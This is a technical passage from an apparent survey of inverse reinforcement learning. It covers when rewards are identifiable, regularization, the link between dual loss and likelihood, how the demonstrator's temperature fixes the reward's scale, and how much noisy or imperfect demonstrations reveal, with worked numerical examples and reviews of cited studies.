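When θ is large, this term dominates. If, for every non-redundant direction, some policy has a higher weighted feature total than the demonstrator, then g eventually rises in all those directions and must have a minimum. This condition requires f_D to lie in the relative interior of the set of attainable feature expectations. *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) defines relative interior for convex sets in general. Here it means that, for any weighting of the features, either all points of the set have the same weighted total, or the total for f_D lies strictly between the lowest and the highest. The first case covers sets that are flat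 in some directions, such as the segment from (0, 0) to (9, 10).

The same criterion is standard for exponential families, which are distributions whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of statistics. The trajectory-level law with linear rewards is one of them. According to *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011), a family without redundant statistics has a finite maximum likelihood estimate exactly when the observed statistics lie in the relative interior, and that estimate is unique. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (2009) names the two ways in which uniqueness can fail. Along a direction of constancy, such as (1, −0.9), the likelihood never changes, so there are many best estimates. Along a direction of recession, the likelihood never falls, and if it rises, as it does for a demonstrator who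 always goes to B, there is no best estimate.

A noisy demonstrator can cause the same problem in a small sample. In the earlier example of a single state with three actions whose rewards are 3, 2 and 0, the third action has probability 0.035 at λ = 1, so about half of all samples of 20 choices do not contain it. In those samples, if each action has its own feature, the third action's weight tends to minus infinity relative to the others. The difference between the first two weights still converges to the log ratio of the two actions' counts, provided that both appear. This limit, called an extended maximum likelihood estimate, is equivalent to removing the third action from the model and fitting the rest.

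Random transitions can even put the observed features outside the attainable set. Suppose a driver's trips cover ten days, an average of three are rainy whatever the driver does, and one feature counts rainy days. If it rained on four days in the demonstrations, no policy would match that count in expectation. Raising the weight on rain by 1 adds 3 to J(θ) and 4 to θ·f_D, so the dual loss falls by 1 each time, without limit, and gradient descent would keep raising the inferred reward for rain.

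### What an L2 penalty selects

Analysts often add an L2 penalty, (α/2) times the sum of the squared weights, to the dual loss. The penalized loss has exactly one minimum for any α > 0, at which

f_D − f(π_θ) = αθ.

The penalty makes the weights smaller but leaves some feature mismatch. In the example with one feature and α = 1, it lowers the estimated weight from 1 to 0.64. If some finite weights match the features exactly, then as α goes to zero, the solution approaches the matching weights with the smallest sum of squares. These weights have no component in the kernel of the Hessian.

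With the redundant feature, this rule selects the weights (0.448, 0.497), which split the reward between being in B and choosing to go there. The demonstrator's behavior doesn't support this split, which depends on the features' units. If the analyst recorded being in B as 10 instead of 1, the penalty would select a reward of 0.988 for being in B and 0.011 for choosing it. The two rewards predict different behavior when the dynamics change. If "go to B" left an agent in A, the agent would still choose it 62% of the time under the first reward and 50% under the second. Unless the analyst adds an assumption that identifies the reward, a regularizer's selection among equivalent rewards reflects a preference built into the penalty. econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation of a software package for estimating such models, makes this point about IQ-Learn.

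The penalty also guarantees a finite reward estimate for a deterministic demonstrator, but the penalty then determines the estimate's size. For the demonstrator who always goes to B, the estimate is 1.66 with α = 1 and 5.63 with α = 0.01.

In the rain example, a small penalty gives rain a large weight. The mismatch of one rainy day is the same under every policy, so the selected weight on rain is 1/α, or 10 when α = 0.1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a general remedy for unidentified directions, which is to project θ onto the directions orthogonal to the kernel before computing the loss. Equivalent weights then have the same loss, and an L2 penalty sets the component in the kernel to zero.

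### When the dual and the likelihood agree

An observer could instead choose the weights that make the demonstrator's actions most likely. To compare the two methods, take a finite horizon without discounting and write V for the soft value function of the reward θ·φ. Adding the log-policy equations for the steps of a trajectory and changing the sign gives

−λ Σ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) = J(θ) − Σ θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ) + Σ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)|sₜ,aₜ] ).

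The left side is λ times the negative log-likelihood of the actions. The first two terms on the right are the trajectory's contribution to the dual loss. The last sum measures the agent's luck, which is how much better the states it reached were than the average outcome of its actions. It includes a term V(s₀) − J(θ) for the starting state.

Luck averages to zero over the true transition probabilities, whatever policy the demonstrator follows. With unlimited data, the two methods therefore minimize the same function of θ, up to the factor λ. If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, luck is zero on every trajectory, so the two methods agree exactly in any sample. If only the starting state is random, they still agree exactly when J is computed from the observed starting states. With discounting, the log probability at step t needs a weight of γᵗ in the likelihood,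 as in Gleave and Toyer.

In a finite sample with random transitions, the luck terms do not cancel, and they can make the negative log-likelihood nonconvex. Each term contains V(sₜ₊₁) minus an average of such values. Both are convex in θ, but their difference need not be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two decisions, two states x and y, and λ = 1. The agent starts in x, where action a leads to y and action b leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each. The first decision gives no reward. At the second, action a gives θ_x in x and θ_y in y, and b gives nothing. The observer has a single trajectory, in which the agent chose b, happened to reach y and then chose a.

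| Weights (θ_x, θ_y) | Dual loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The weights in the middle row are the midpoint of those in the other two. The negative log-likelihood is higher at this midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex, and a search that only moves downhill on it may stop at weights that are not the best. The dual loss is lower at the midpoint, which is consistent with convexity.

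The problem also occurs with real data. Zeng and colleagues report that the undiscounted log-likelihood is not concave for one group of the data in Rust's study of dynamic discrete choice. They prefer to maximize −g(θ), which uses the known transition probabilities in place of the observed transitions. However, the likelihood has an advantage in the rain example. The probabilities of the driver's actions do not depend on the weight on rain, so an unlucky run of weather cannot push that weight to infinity.

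Maximum likelihood also extends easily to rewards that are not linear in their parameters, such as neural networks. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification then no longer applies, although the method still appears to work well in practice. The dual loss is still convex in the reward but generally not in a network's parameters, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best fit.

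## Temperature and the scale of the reward

In the two-state example, the fitted weight of 1 for being in B assumes λ = 1. If λ were 2, the same behavior would give a weight of 2. Many IRL methods leave the temperature out of their formulas, which amounts to setting it to 1 and measuring reward in units of the demonstrator's noise. An observer who does not know the temperature has one more unknown than the earlier counts included.

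### Why behavior fixes only the ratio

Multiply the reward and the temperature by the same positive number c. For an MCE demonstrator, the objective becomes

E[ Σ γᵗ ( cR(sₜ,aₜ) + cλH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ] = c E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

Multiplying both the reward and the temperature λ by the same positive constant c does not change the behavior that either model predicts. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, a policy's score is its expected return plus λ times its causal entropy. Every score is multiplied by c, so the best policy stays the best. In the Boltzmann-rational model, Q* becomes cQ*. The softmax then contains cQ*(s,a)/(cλ), which equals Q*(s,a)/λ, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

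Neither argument uses the transition probabilities, the discount factor or the horizon. A demonstrator with reward R and temperature λ therefore behaves exactly like one with reward cR and temperature cλ in every environment. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one remains no matter how many environments the observer sees. A known end to the task does not fix the scale if the terminal reward is zero, because multiplying zero by c leaves it unchanged.

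Behavior can thus determine at most R/λ. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) counts n + 1 undetermined numbers for an MCE demonstrator in a single environment: the n values of v and the temperature. The characterization by Skalse and colleagues does not include scaling among its transformations because it takes the inverse temperature as given.

### When the scale matters

An observer who only wants an optimal policy can ignore the scale of the reward, because R and cR rank all policies in the same order for any c > 0. To predict the demonstrator's choices, the observer needs the ratio R/λ, which can be inferred from behavior. Rescaling R without rescaling λ by the same factor would make the predictions wrong.

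The absolute scale matters when the observer combines the inferred reward with something measured in other units. Suppose rewards are in euros and each trip to B now has a €0.50 toll. The observed log odds of 0.9 mean that going to B is worth 0.9λ. If λ = €1, the benefit is €0.90 and the trip is worth the toll, but if λ = €0.50, the benefit is €0.45 and an optimal agent would not go.

Adding up the rewards of several people raises the same problem. Suppose one person chooses a park over a library with log odds of 2, and another chooses the library with log odds of 1. If both have a temperature of 1, the park has the higher total reward, by 2 − 1 = 1. If the second person's temperature is instead 3, the library is worth 3 more to that person and has the higher total, by 3 − 2 = 1. Their choices fit both cases equally well.

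### Ratios of temperatures

Two demonstrators who share a reward reveal how their temperatures compare. Let two MCE demonstrators act in the same environment, with temperatures λ₁ and λ₂. Subtracting their reward formulas gives

λ₁ log π₁(a|s) − λ₂ log π₂(a|s) = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')]

for some function ψ of the state, so the left side must be a shaping term. If two pairs of temperatures with different ratios both satisfied this equation, a combination of the two equations would make log π₁ itself a shaping term. The zero reward would then explain π₁, which would have to be uniform, and the same holds for π₂. Unless both demonstrators choose uniformly everywhere, only one ratio fits.

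For two Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the first's log odds are λ₂/λ₁ times the second's in every state. This ratio need not hold for MCE demonstrators, because temperature also changes how much they value future options. It does hold in the two-state example, where a second demonstrator with log odds of 1.8 instead of 0.9 would have half the temperature.

The assumption of a shared reward is falsifiable. Under this assumption, one policy and the ratio of temperatures determine the other policy. With 100 states and five actions, that second policy has 400 independent probabilities, and the ratio is the only free parameter available to fit them.

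The proof requires both demonstrators to act in the same environment, because it treats both shaping terms as members of one family. Suppose the second demonstrator acts in a copy of the two-state example where the actions have swapped destinations, and both demonstrators move to B with probability 0.711. A reward of 1 for being in B explains this behavior if both temperatures are 1. But the behavior also fits a temperature of 1 for the first demonstrator and 2 for the second, with a reward of 1.5 for being in B and a penalty of 0.45 for the action labeled "go to B". Requiring the reward to depend only on the state would exclude the second explanation.

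Two kinds of feedback from one person can be treated like feedback from two demonstrators. Suppose the person also compares single steps, and prefers a step in B to a step in A with log odds of 2, regardless of the actions in those steps. If the person's temperature were the same for both kinds of feedback, the log odds in the demonstrations would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If they are 0.9 instead, the person's inverse temperature is twice as high in comparisons as in demonstrations.

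*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this idea to demonstrations collected before and after a robot directs the person's attention to neglected features. It gives the two sets separate vectors of rationality coefficients and one shared vector of reward weights. If each coefficient multiplies the weight of its feature, the choices determine only the products of coefficients and weights. Comparing the two sets can then show how much more closely the person attended to a feature after the prompt, but separating low attention from low importance requires a further assumption, such as that the person attended fully to the features the robot named.

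Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow each demonstrator i to have an inverse temperature βᵢ and a personal bias εᵢ in the reward weights. Their algorithm, IRLEED, fits these together with the shared weights θ. It lowers βᵢ when the model's policy earns more than the demonstrations under the estimated reward, and raises it in the opposite case. The policy of demonstrator i depends on the parameters only through the product

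uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + εᵢ).

Beliaev and Pedarsani state that the true θ maximizes the likelihood but is not the only value that does. If the biases εᵢ may take any value, θ is completely undetermined, because for every θ some εᵢ reproduces each uᵢ. Requiring the biases to average to zero would still allow θ to be any positive combination of the uᵢ. Without biases, nontrivial demonstrations in one environment leave only the common scale and the shaping directions undetermined. The restrictions on εᵢ therefore affect more than the scale of θ in this model.

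### What a known payment adds

Changing the dynamics cannot reveal the temperature, but changing the reward by a known amount can. Suppose an observer sees the demonstrator's policy π, then adds a payment M(s,a) and sees the new policy π'. Under the MCE model,

λ( log π'(a|s) − log π(a|s) ) = M(s,a) + a shaping term.

If two values of λ satisfied this equation, the difference between the log-policies would be a shaping term, and M would be one too. Shaping terms do not affect behavior, so any known payment that changes the demonstrator's behavior determines λ, provided that the payment adds to the existing reward and does not change the temperature.

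In the two-state example, suppose that paying €0.50 for each choice of "go to A" lowers the probability of choosing B from 0.711 to 0.599. The log odds of choosing B fall from 0.9 to 0.4, so €0.50 divided by λ is 0.5, and λ is €1. If the reward is state-only, being in B is worth €1 more per step than being in A.

A reward difference that the observer already knows can replace the experiment, but only if the behavior would determine that difference at a known temperature. A choice between two parking spaces that differ only by €1 in price meets this condition. If a driver picks the cheaper one with log odds of 2, then λ = €0.50. If the two actions lead to different futures, the unknown difference in later value can offset any error in λ.

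We can infer some monetary values without knowing the temperature. When price and travel time are both features with identified weights, the ratio of the weights tells us how much the demonstrator would pay to save a minute, and λ cancels in that ratio.

### Calibration with a known reward

An experimenter can also assign people a reward and measure how consistently they pursue it. If a person in the two-state example earns one point for each step that begins in B and goes to B 60% of the time, the estimate of β is log(0.6/0.4)/0.9 ≈ 0.45. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether calibrating β this way improves inference of an unknown reward.

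The simulations used a 10 × 10 gridworld with tiles of four colors, and the reward for a step depended on the tile's color. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, which the observer used to estimate β, and then five pieces for an unknown reward. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or emergency stops, where the person chose when to halt a robot. The mean error in the estimated β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops.

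Ghosal and colleagues compared rewards inferred with the estimated β, the true β, and a default β of 1. They measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behavior that a policy optimized for the inferred reward fails to achieve. When the person was much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the default led to clearly higher regret, while the estimated β did about as well as the true one. When the person was more consistent than a β of 1 implies, the default barely raised regret but increased the squared error of the inferred reward.

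Overestimating β makes mistakes look deliberate. Under the true reward, a choice that is worse than the best option by Δ has probability at most exp(−βΔ). For a mistake with Δ = 1, this bound is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. An observer who assumes β = 5 will reject the true reward in favor of one under which the mistake was a good choice.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is harmless for a person who never errs, because the true reward then maximizes the likelihood at every assumed β. Their proof omits the denominator of the softmax, and the claim is false in general. For example, if three options have true rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the person picks the first, which has probability 0.44 at β = 1. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 form a vector of the same length but raise that probability to 0.58, so the true reward does not maximize the likelihood. Both rewards favor the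 same option, so the error would not affect an optimal policy here.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry from gridworld experiments with 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, its method performed best when the assumed β was below the true one. The analyst sets β in advance, which also sets the scale of the reward. The paper leaves estimating β to future work.

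A fitted β can partly compensate for errors that are not softmax noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was shortsighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moments. The default β led to a regret of 0.37, the fitted β to 0.11, and a correct model of both biases to 0.05, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting β did not help when the simulated person overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for this person varied more across known rewards, so a β fitted on one reward carried over poorly to others.

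The user study had seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The interface made demonstrations deliberately difficult by running at six steps per second and letting the agent keep sliding when the participant pressed no key. For each reward, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from the other four. Compared with β = 1, this improved the inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost without error. The benefit was clearest when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), a choice that depends on how informative each kind is at the assumed β. The study supports separate calibration for each kind of feedback in this game, but with 35 trials from seven people, it provides little evidence about how widely β varies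 between people.

Calibration fixes the scale by assuming that people adopt the assigned reward and that their temperature, measured in the same units, is unchanged for the reward of interest. But a participant who cares little about points on a screen will look noisier in the calibration than in a task that matters to them. Ghosal and colleagues describe the procedure as a way to study the importance of β rather than a practical method, and suggest that an observer could instead average over possible rewards while estimating β. This requires a prior belief about the size of rewards, which would supply the scale.

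### Assuming the length of the reward

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates the reward and the temperature together, without a calibration phase, in two-player zero-sum games. In the entropy-regularized version of these games, each player's strategy is a softmax of that player's expected payoffs against the other's strategy, and both players have the same temperature λ.

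The payoffs are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. Taking the log odds of each action against a reference action turns the equilibrium conditions into linear equations,

Xθ = λy,

where y contains the observed log odds and X contains differences in features, averaged over the opponent's choices. Least squares gives an estimate of θ/λ. To separate the two, Virk and colleagues assume that θ has a known length, which they set to 1. The temperature is then 1 divided by the length of the estimated ratio, and multiplying the ratio by this temperature gives θ.

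The solution is unique exactly when X has as many independent columns as there are weights and at least one player does not choose uniformly. If the first condition fails, the method returns a set of weights and temperatures that fit the data within a tolerance.

In simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2, the method was nearly as accurate as one that was given the temperature. The table shows the mean error (the distance between the estimated and true weights) over 50 trials with 10,000 observations each.

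| Temperature used | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated, assuming length 1 | 0.124 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors in the last two rows are almost entirely due to scale. Halving the temperature halves the estimated weights, which puts them 0.5 away from a true vector of length 1, and doubling it puts them 1 away. The normalization removes these errors by supplying the correct length, which the observer would rarely know outside a simulation.

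Virk and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong length for θ in games where the true length was 5. As they varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, the estimated temperature changed in proportion, while the error in the direction of θ stayed low. The choices thus determine the relative importance of the features, but the estimated temperature also depends on the assumed length.

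For games with several states, Virk and colleagues similarly assume that the action values are a weighted sum of features and that the weight vector has a known length. This is harder to justify than assuming a known length for the reward, because action values also depend on the dynamics, the discount factor and the entropy bonuses.

To normalize the reward of a single MCE demonstrator, Zhu and colleagues first use potential shaping to make the average reward over actions zero in every state, with averaging weights the analyst chooses. Exactly one reward in each shaping family satisfies this condition. They then divide the reward and the temperature by the length of the reward, a weighted root mean square over states and actions. Unless the demonstrator chooses uniformly in every state, the policy uniquely determines the normalized reward and temperature.

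With equal weights, normalization gives the demonstrator in the two-state example a reward of 1 for going to B, a reward of −1 for going to A, and a temperature of 2.22. The behavior came from a reward of 1 for being in B and a temperature of 1. The normalized values reproduce the choices, since 2/2.22 = 0.9, but they do not recover the original temperature.

Zhu and colleagues use this normalization to sort unlabeled trajectories by reward and temperature. Each trajectory comes from one pair of reward and temperature, and any reward can occur with any temperature. They applied the model to 140 yearly trajectories from the autumn migration of 79 white storks, on a grid of 7,893 cells. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, favored four rewards and three temperatures (0.544, 0.801 and 1.048). Three rewards with three temperatures scored almost as well, while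 four rewards with one common temperature scored far worse. Among birds with the same reward, higher temperatures generally went with less consistent flight directions.

Within a reward class, the highest temperature is about 1.9 times the lowest, regardless of the normalization. Comparisons between classes depend on the normalization, because different averaging weights would change the lengths of the four rewards, and therefore their temperatures, by different factors. If all classes share the same three temperature levels under one set of weights, the levels would generally differ between classes under another.

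### A different temperature in every state

All these methods assume that a demonstrator's temperature stays the same across the states of a task. But people may choose more carefully when they have time to think or know the situation well. If the temperature λ(s) can differ freely between states, the observer can learn much less about the reward from noisy choices.

With two actions, the log odds in a state are

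log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ) / λ(s).

Any positive gap in action values fits positive log odds, because λ(s) can take whatever value makes the equation true. The observer learns only which of the two actions has the higher value, or that their values are equal. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the set of consistent rewards is as large as for an optimal one. For an MCE demonstrator, the action values also depend on the temperatures in later states.

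With three or more actions, behavior still determines the relative sizes of the reward gaps within a state. In the earlier single state with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the log odds of the first action are 1 against the second and 3 against the third. Changing the temperature scales both equally, so the first is always a third of the second. If the demonstrator doesn't choose uniformly in any state, the number of free parameters in R(s,a) rises from n to 2n, one more for each state's unknown temperature. With 100 states and five actions, this leaves 200 of 500 dimensions undetermined. With two actions, the whole table has only 2n entries.

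Letting the temperature λ(s) vary freely across states also weakens tests of the reward class. Log odds of 0.9 in state A and 0.5 in state B contradict a state-only reward if both states have the same temperature. But if the temperature is 1 in A and 1.8 in B, both log odds fit a value difference of 0.9. Doubling the temperatures and the value difference fits equally well. To recover the value differences, the observer must either restrict how λ(s) varies, for example by assuming that states with the same time pressure share one temperature, or measure λ(s) in each state with a payment.

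Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β even more finely, with a separate value for each comparison. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers from a language model and a reward model learns from their preferences. A single choice cannot reveal its own β, so a second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the preference. A fixed formula converts this estimate into

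β = 1 / ( 1 + exp( h(D − D₀) ) ),

where h and D₀ are constants that Horter and colleagues tune on validation data. The formula keeps β between 0 and 1, and this range fixes the scale of the learned rewards.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, with training data in which the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. The resulting models preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained with a constant β did. However, D depends on which answer the person chose, so β is not a temperature in the usual sense. Suppose the unbiased answer has a reward 2 higher, and β is 0.9 if the person chooses it and 0.1 if the person chooses the biased one. The comparison formula then gives a probability of 0.86 for choosing the unbiased answer and 0.45 for choosing the biased one, which sum to more than 1. Here β acts as a weight on each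 piece of evidence, and its value comes from the second model's judgment rather than from any regularity in the choices.

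## How much a finite number of choices reveals

An observer who knows the temperature must still estimate the choice probabilities from a limited number of choices. A simple estimate of an action's probability in a state is the fraction of visits to that state on which the demonstrator takes the action. The inversion formulas use the logarithm of this estimate, so small errors in the probabilities of rare actions become large errors in the inferred reward.

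### Rare actions and the logarithm

Suppose the demonstrator visits a state N times and takes a certain action there with probability p. The observed share has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). A small error in p changes log p by that error divided by p, so the standard error of log p is about

√( (1−p) / (Np) ).

With 1,000 visits to a state, the standard error of an action's estimated log-probability is approximately 0.03 if the action has probability 0.5 and 1.0 if it has probability 0.001. The second action appears once on average, but in 37% of samples it never appears, which makes its estimated log-policy reward minus infinity. If it appears twice instead of once, the estimate rises by 0.69λ.

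Near-optimal demonstrators rarely choose actions that are much worse than the best one. They choose an action that is worse by Δ only exp(−Δ/λ) times as often as the best action. For a gap of 1, they choose the worse action about once for every 7 choices of the best action at λ = 0.5, once for every 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and once for every 485 million at λ = 0.05. The number of observations needed to measure a gap therefore grows exponentially with Δ/λ.

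Other good actions can make a bad one rarer still. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the action values in a state differ by at most Γ, each of the k actions has a probability of at least

1 / ( 1 + (k − 1)exp(Γ/λ) ).

With five actions, Γ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this lower bound is one in 88,000. An action's probability equals the bound when the other four actions tie for best.

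Until the demonstrator chooses the worse of two actions, the data give only a lower bound on the gap in value between them. If λ = 0.1 and the demonstrator makes the same choice 100 times in a row, the observer can conclude with 95% confidence that the gap is at least 0.35. Ten thousand identical choices raise this bound only to 0.81.

How much these errors matter depends on how the observer weights them. Belomestny and colleagues weight the squared error of each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it. Multiplying the squared error of log p by p gives (1−p)/N, which stays small however rare the action is. Their bound on the reward error therefore depends on the smallest action probability only through its logarithm. This measure suits an observer who needs accurate rewards where the demonstrator usually goes, but it is less suitable for learning how bad an avoided disaster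 would be, because the disaster has almost no weight.

### The information in one choice

If λ is known, the Fisher information in a single choice between two actions measures how precisely that choice can determine Δ, the difference between their values. After N independent choices, the best estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(N × information per choice).

The probability of the better action is p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/λ)). If Δ rises slightly, p rises by p(1−p)/λ times that amount. The variance of one choice, coded as 0 or 1, is p(1−p). The information is the square of the first quantity's slope, p(1−p)/λ, divided by this variance:

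p(1−p) / λ².

Lowering the temperature increases the factor 1/λ² because the demonstrator responds more sharply to differences in value, but it reduces p(1−p) because the worse action becomes rare. The table shows the result for a gap of 1.

| λ | Probability of the better action | Information per choice | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |
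| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.166 | 600 |
| 0.42 | 0.915 | 0.439 | 230 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |

The information peaks at λ ≈ 0.42, where the demonstrator takes the better action about 92% of the time. It is about 97 times smaller at λ = 0.1 and about 7 times smaller at λ = 2. The first row understates the difficulty, because the standard-error formula assumes a large sample of both actions. At λ = 0.1, the observer expects to see the worse action only once in 22,000 choices.

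Moderate randomness is therefore the most informative, and the best temperature for a gap of Δ is 0.42Δ. No single temperature suits all the gaps in a task. At λ = 0.42, which is best for a gap of 1, the demonstrator would take an action that is worse by 5 only about once in 150,000 choices. This result applies to estimating the size of the gap. An observer who only wants to know which action is better can learn it from one choice by a perfectly optimal demonstrator, provided there is no tie.

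An observer who cannot change the demonstrator's temperature may be able to learn more from each choice by raising the stakes. Suppose λ = 1 and a person values a minute in a quiet room 0.1 more than a minute in a noisy one. The person picks the quiet room 52.5% of the time when offered one minute in either. If the values of the minutes add up, the gap grows to 2.4 when the offer is 24 minutes, and the person picks the quiet room 92% of the time. That choice gives about 176 times as much information about the difference in value per minute as the one-minute choice does.

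*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general procedure for making this kind of choice when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. After each demonstration, the observer updates a probability distribution over rewards, then selects the environment where the next demonstration is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most.

### Experiments with imperfect demonstrators

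In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ran the most direct test of whether imperfect behavior helps an observer infer rewards. They simulated demonstrators in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew how the demonstrator made decisions and computed exact probabilities for all 64 reward functions from trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The study scored the observer by log loss, which is lower when the observer assigns the true reward function a higher probability.

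Chan and colleagues compared an optimal demonstrator with eight imperfect ones. One chose actions by a softmax and anticipated its own future mistakes but received no entropy bonus, so it differed slightly from both the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models. Others were shortsighted, optimistic about chance events or averse to losses. They varied the strength of each bias. At 30 steps, the best setting of every type except loss aversion gave a lower log loss than the optimal demonstrator (p < 0.001). Optimism gave the lowest loss, followed by an illusion of control and then softmax noise with β = 10, a value that applies only to rewards of this size.

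The advantage grew with the length of the trajectory, which may be because short trajectories contain too little information for a large advantage. Identifying one of 64 equally likely rewards takes 6 bits, and a choice between two actions provides at most 1 bit. Three steps can therefore provide at most half the information the observer needs, regardless of the demonstrator.

Chan and colleagues also prove that softmax behavior can be arbitrarily more informative than optimal behavior. In their example, one action has a reward of 0 and the other has a whole-number reward from 1 up to some limit. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. With β = 1, a softmax agent takes the worse action about 12 times in 100,000 choices if the better action's reward is 9, and about 4.5 times if it is 10. An observer who sees only the agent's choices would need roughly 100,000 of them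 to tell these two rewards apart.

Imperfections other than randomness can also help. In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead a driver planned while merging, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on speed. The table shows how much information the observer gained, out of a possible log 4 ≈ 1.386.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
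|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way under all four weights. More shortsighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The gains are close to those expected if two of the four weights led to overtaking at a horizon of 3 (0.693) and one did at a horizon of 5 (0.562). The shortsighted drivers were informative because their behavior varied more with the reward, even though they did not choose at random.

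In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues study noisy comparisons between items, made by several teachers with different known values of β. For each random pair of items, their algorithm asks the teacher whose answer would, on average, make the observer's beliefs most accurate. It often chose a less rational teacher, and it outperformed always asking the most rational one. Barnett and colleagues also warn against the common practice of choosing queries whose answers rule out the largest volume of possible rewards, because a higher β always rules out more but does not always make the observer's beliefs more accurate. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) extends the approach to teachers whose β is unknown and who charge different amounts per answer.

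The most informative kind of feedback can also depend on how noisy a person's choices are. Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops from simulated people, with the same β for all three. Demonstrations gave the most information at high β, but comparisons gave more than demonstrations at low β. A demonstrator chooses among many trajectories, and a very noisy demonstrator often picks one that hardly distinguishes between the candidate rewards. An observer who designs a comparison can leave such trajectories out.

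Inferior actions are informative even when the demonstrator takes them deliberately. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study an agent that learns which option is best by repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. They prove that the less the agent explores, the stricter the limit on how accurately any observer can estimate the payoffs. For agents that favor options whose payoffs could plausibly be high, they give estimators that achieve the best possible tradeoff between exploration and accuracy.

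### Seldom-visited states and estimated dynamics

Even a moderately random demonstrator reveals little in a state it seldom enters. In 10,000 steps, a state visited once every thousand steps provides only ten choices. If the better of two actions has probability 0.711, the standard error of the log odds is about 0.70 in that state, compared with 0.03 in a state visited on half of the steps.

With the log-policy reward, an error in an estimated log probability affects only the state where it occurs. If the analyst instead sets the reward of a reference action a₀ to zero, the error can spread, because the value of a state then depends on the estimated log probability of a₀ there and, with discounting, in all the states that may follow. The error in the value can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the largest error in λ log π(a₀|s), or ten times at γ = 0.9. These errors are smaller when the demonstrator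 often takes a₀.

If the observer must also estimate the transition probabilities, rare actions introduce a second source of error. Cao and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the recorded outcomes of each action in each state, and a rare action has few. If an action is seen ten times in a state and leads to either of two next states with probability 1/2, the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.16. If those two states differ in value by 10, the error in the action's reward would be about 1.4 at γ = 0.9. Rolland and colleagues show that the error in the estimated transition matrices shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

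### Two actions with almost the same effect

Some rewards remain hard to estimate even with plenty of data on every action. Recovering a state-only reward, or a reward shared by two demonstrators, means solving linear equations for the unknown values. The coefficient matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks different combinations of those values. Solving the equations divides errors in the data by the singular values, so small ones magnify the errors. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because the equations leave a constant undetermined.

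Small errors in a policy can produce much larger errors in the inferred reward. In one experiment, an algorithm received the exact policies of two agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 in an environment with ten states and five actions. It stopped slightly short of an exact fit, leaving errors on the order of 0.001 in the policies and 0.1 in the rewards.

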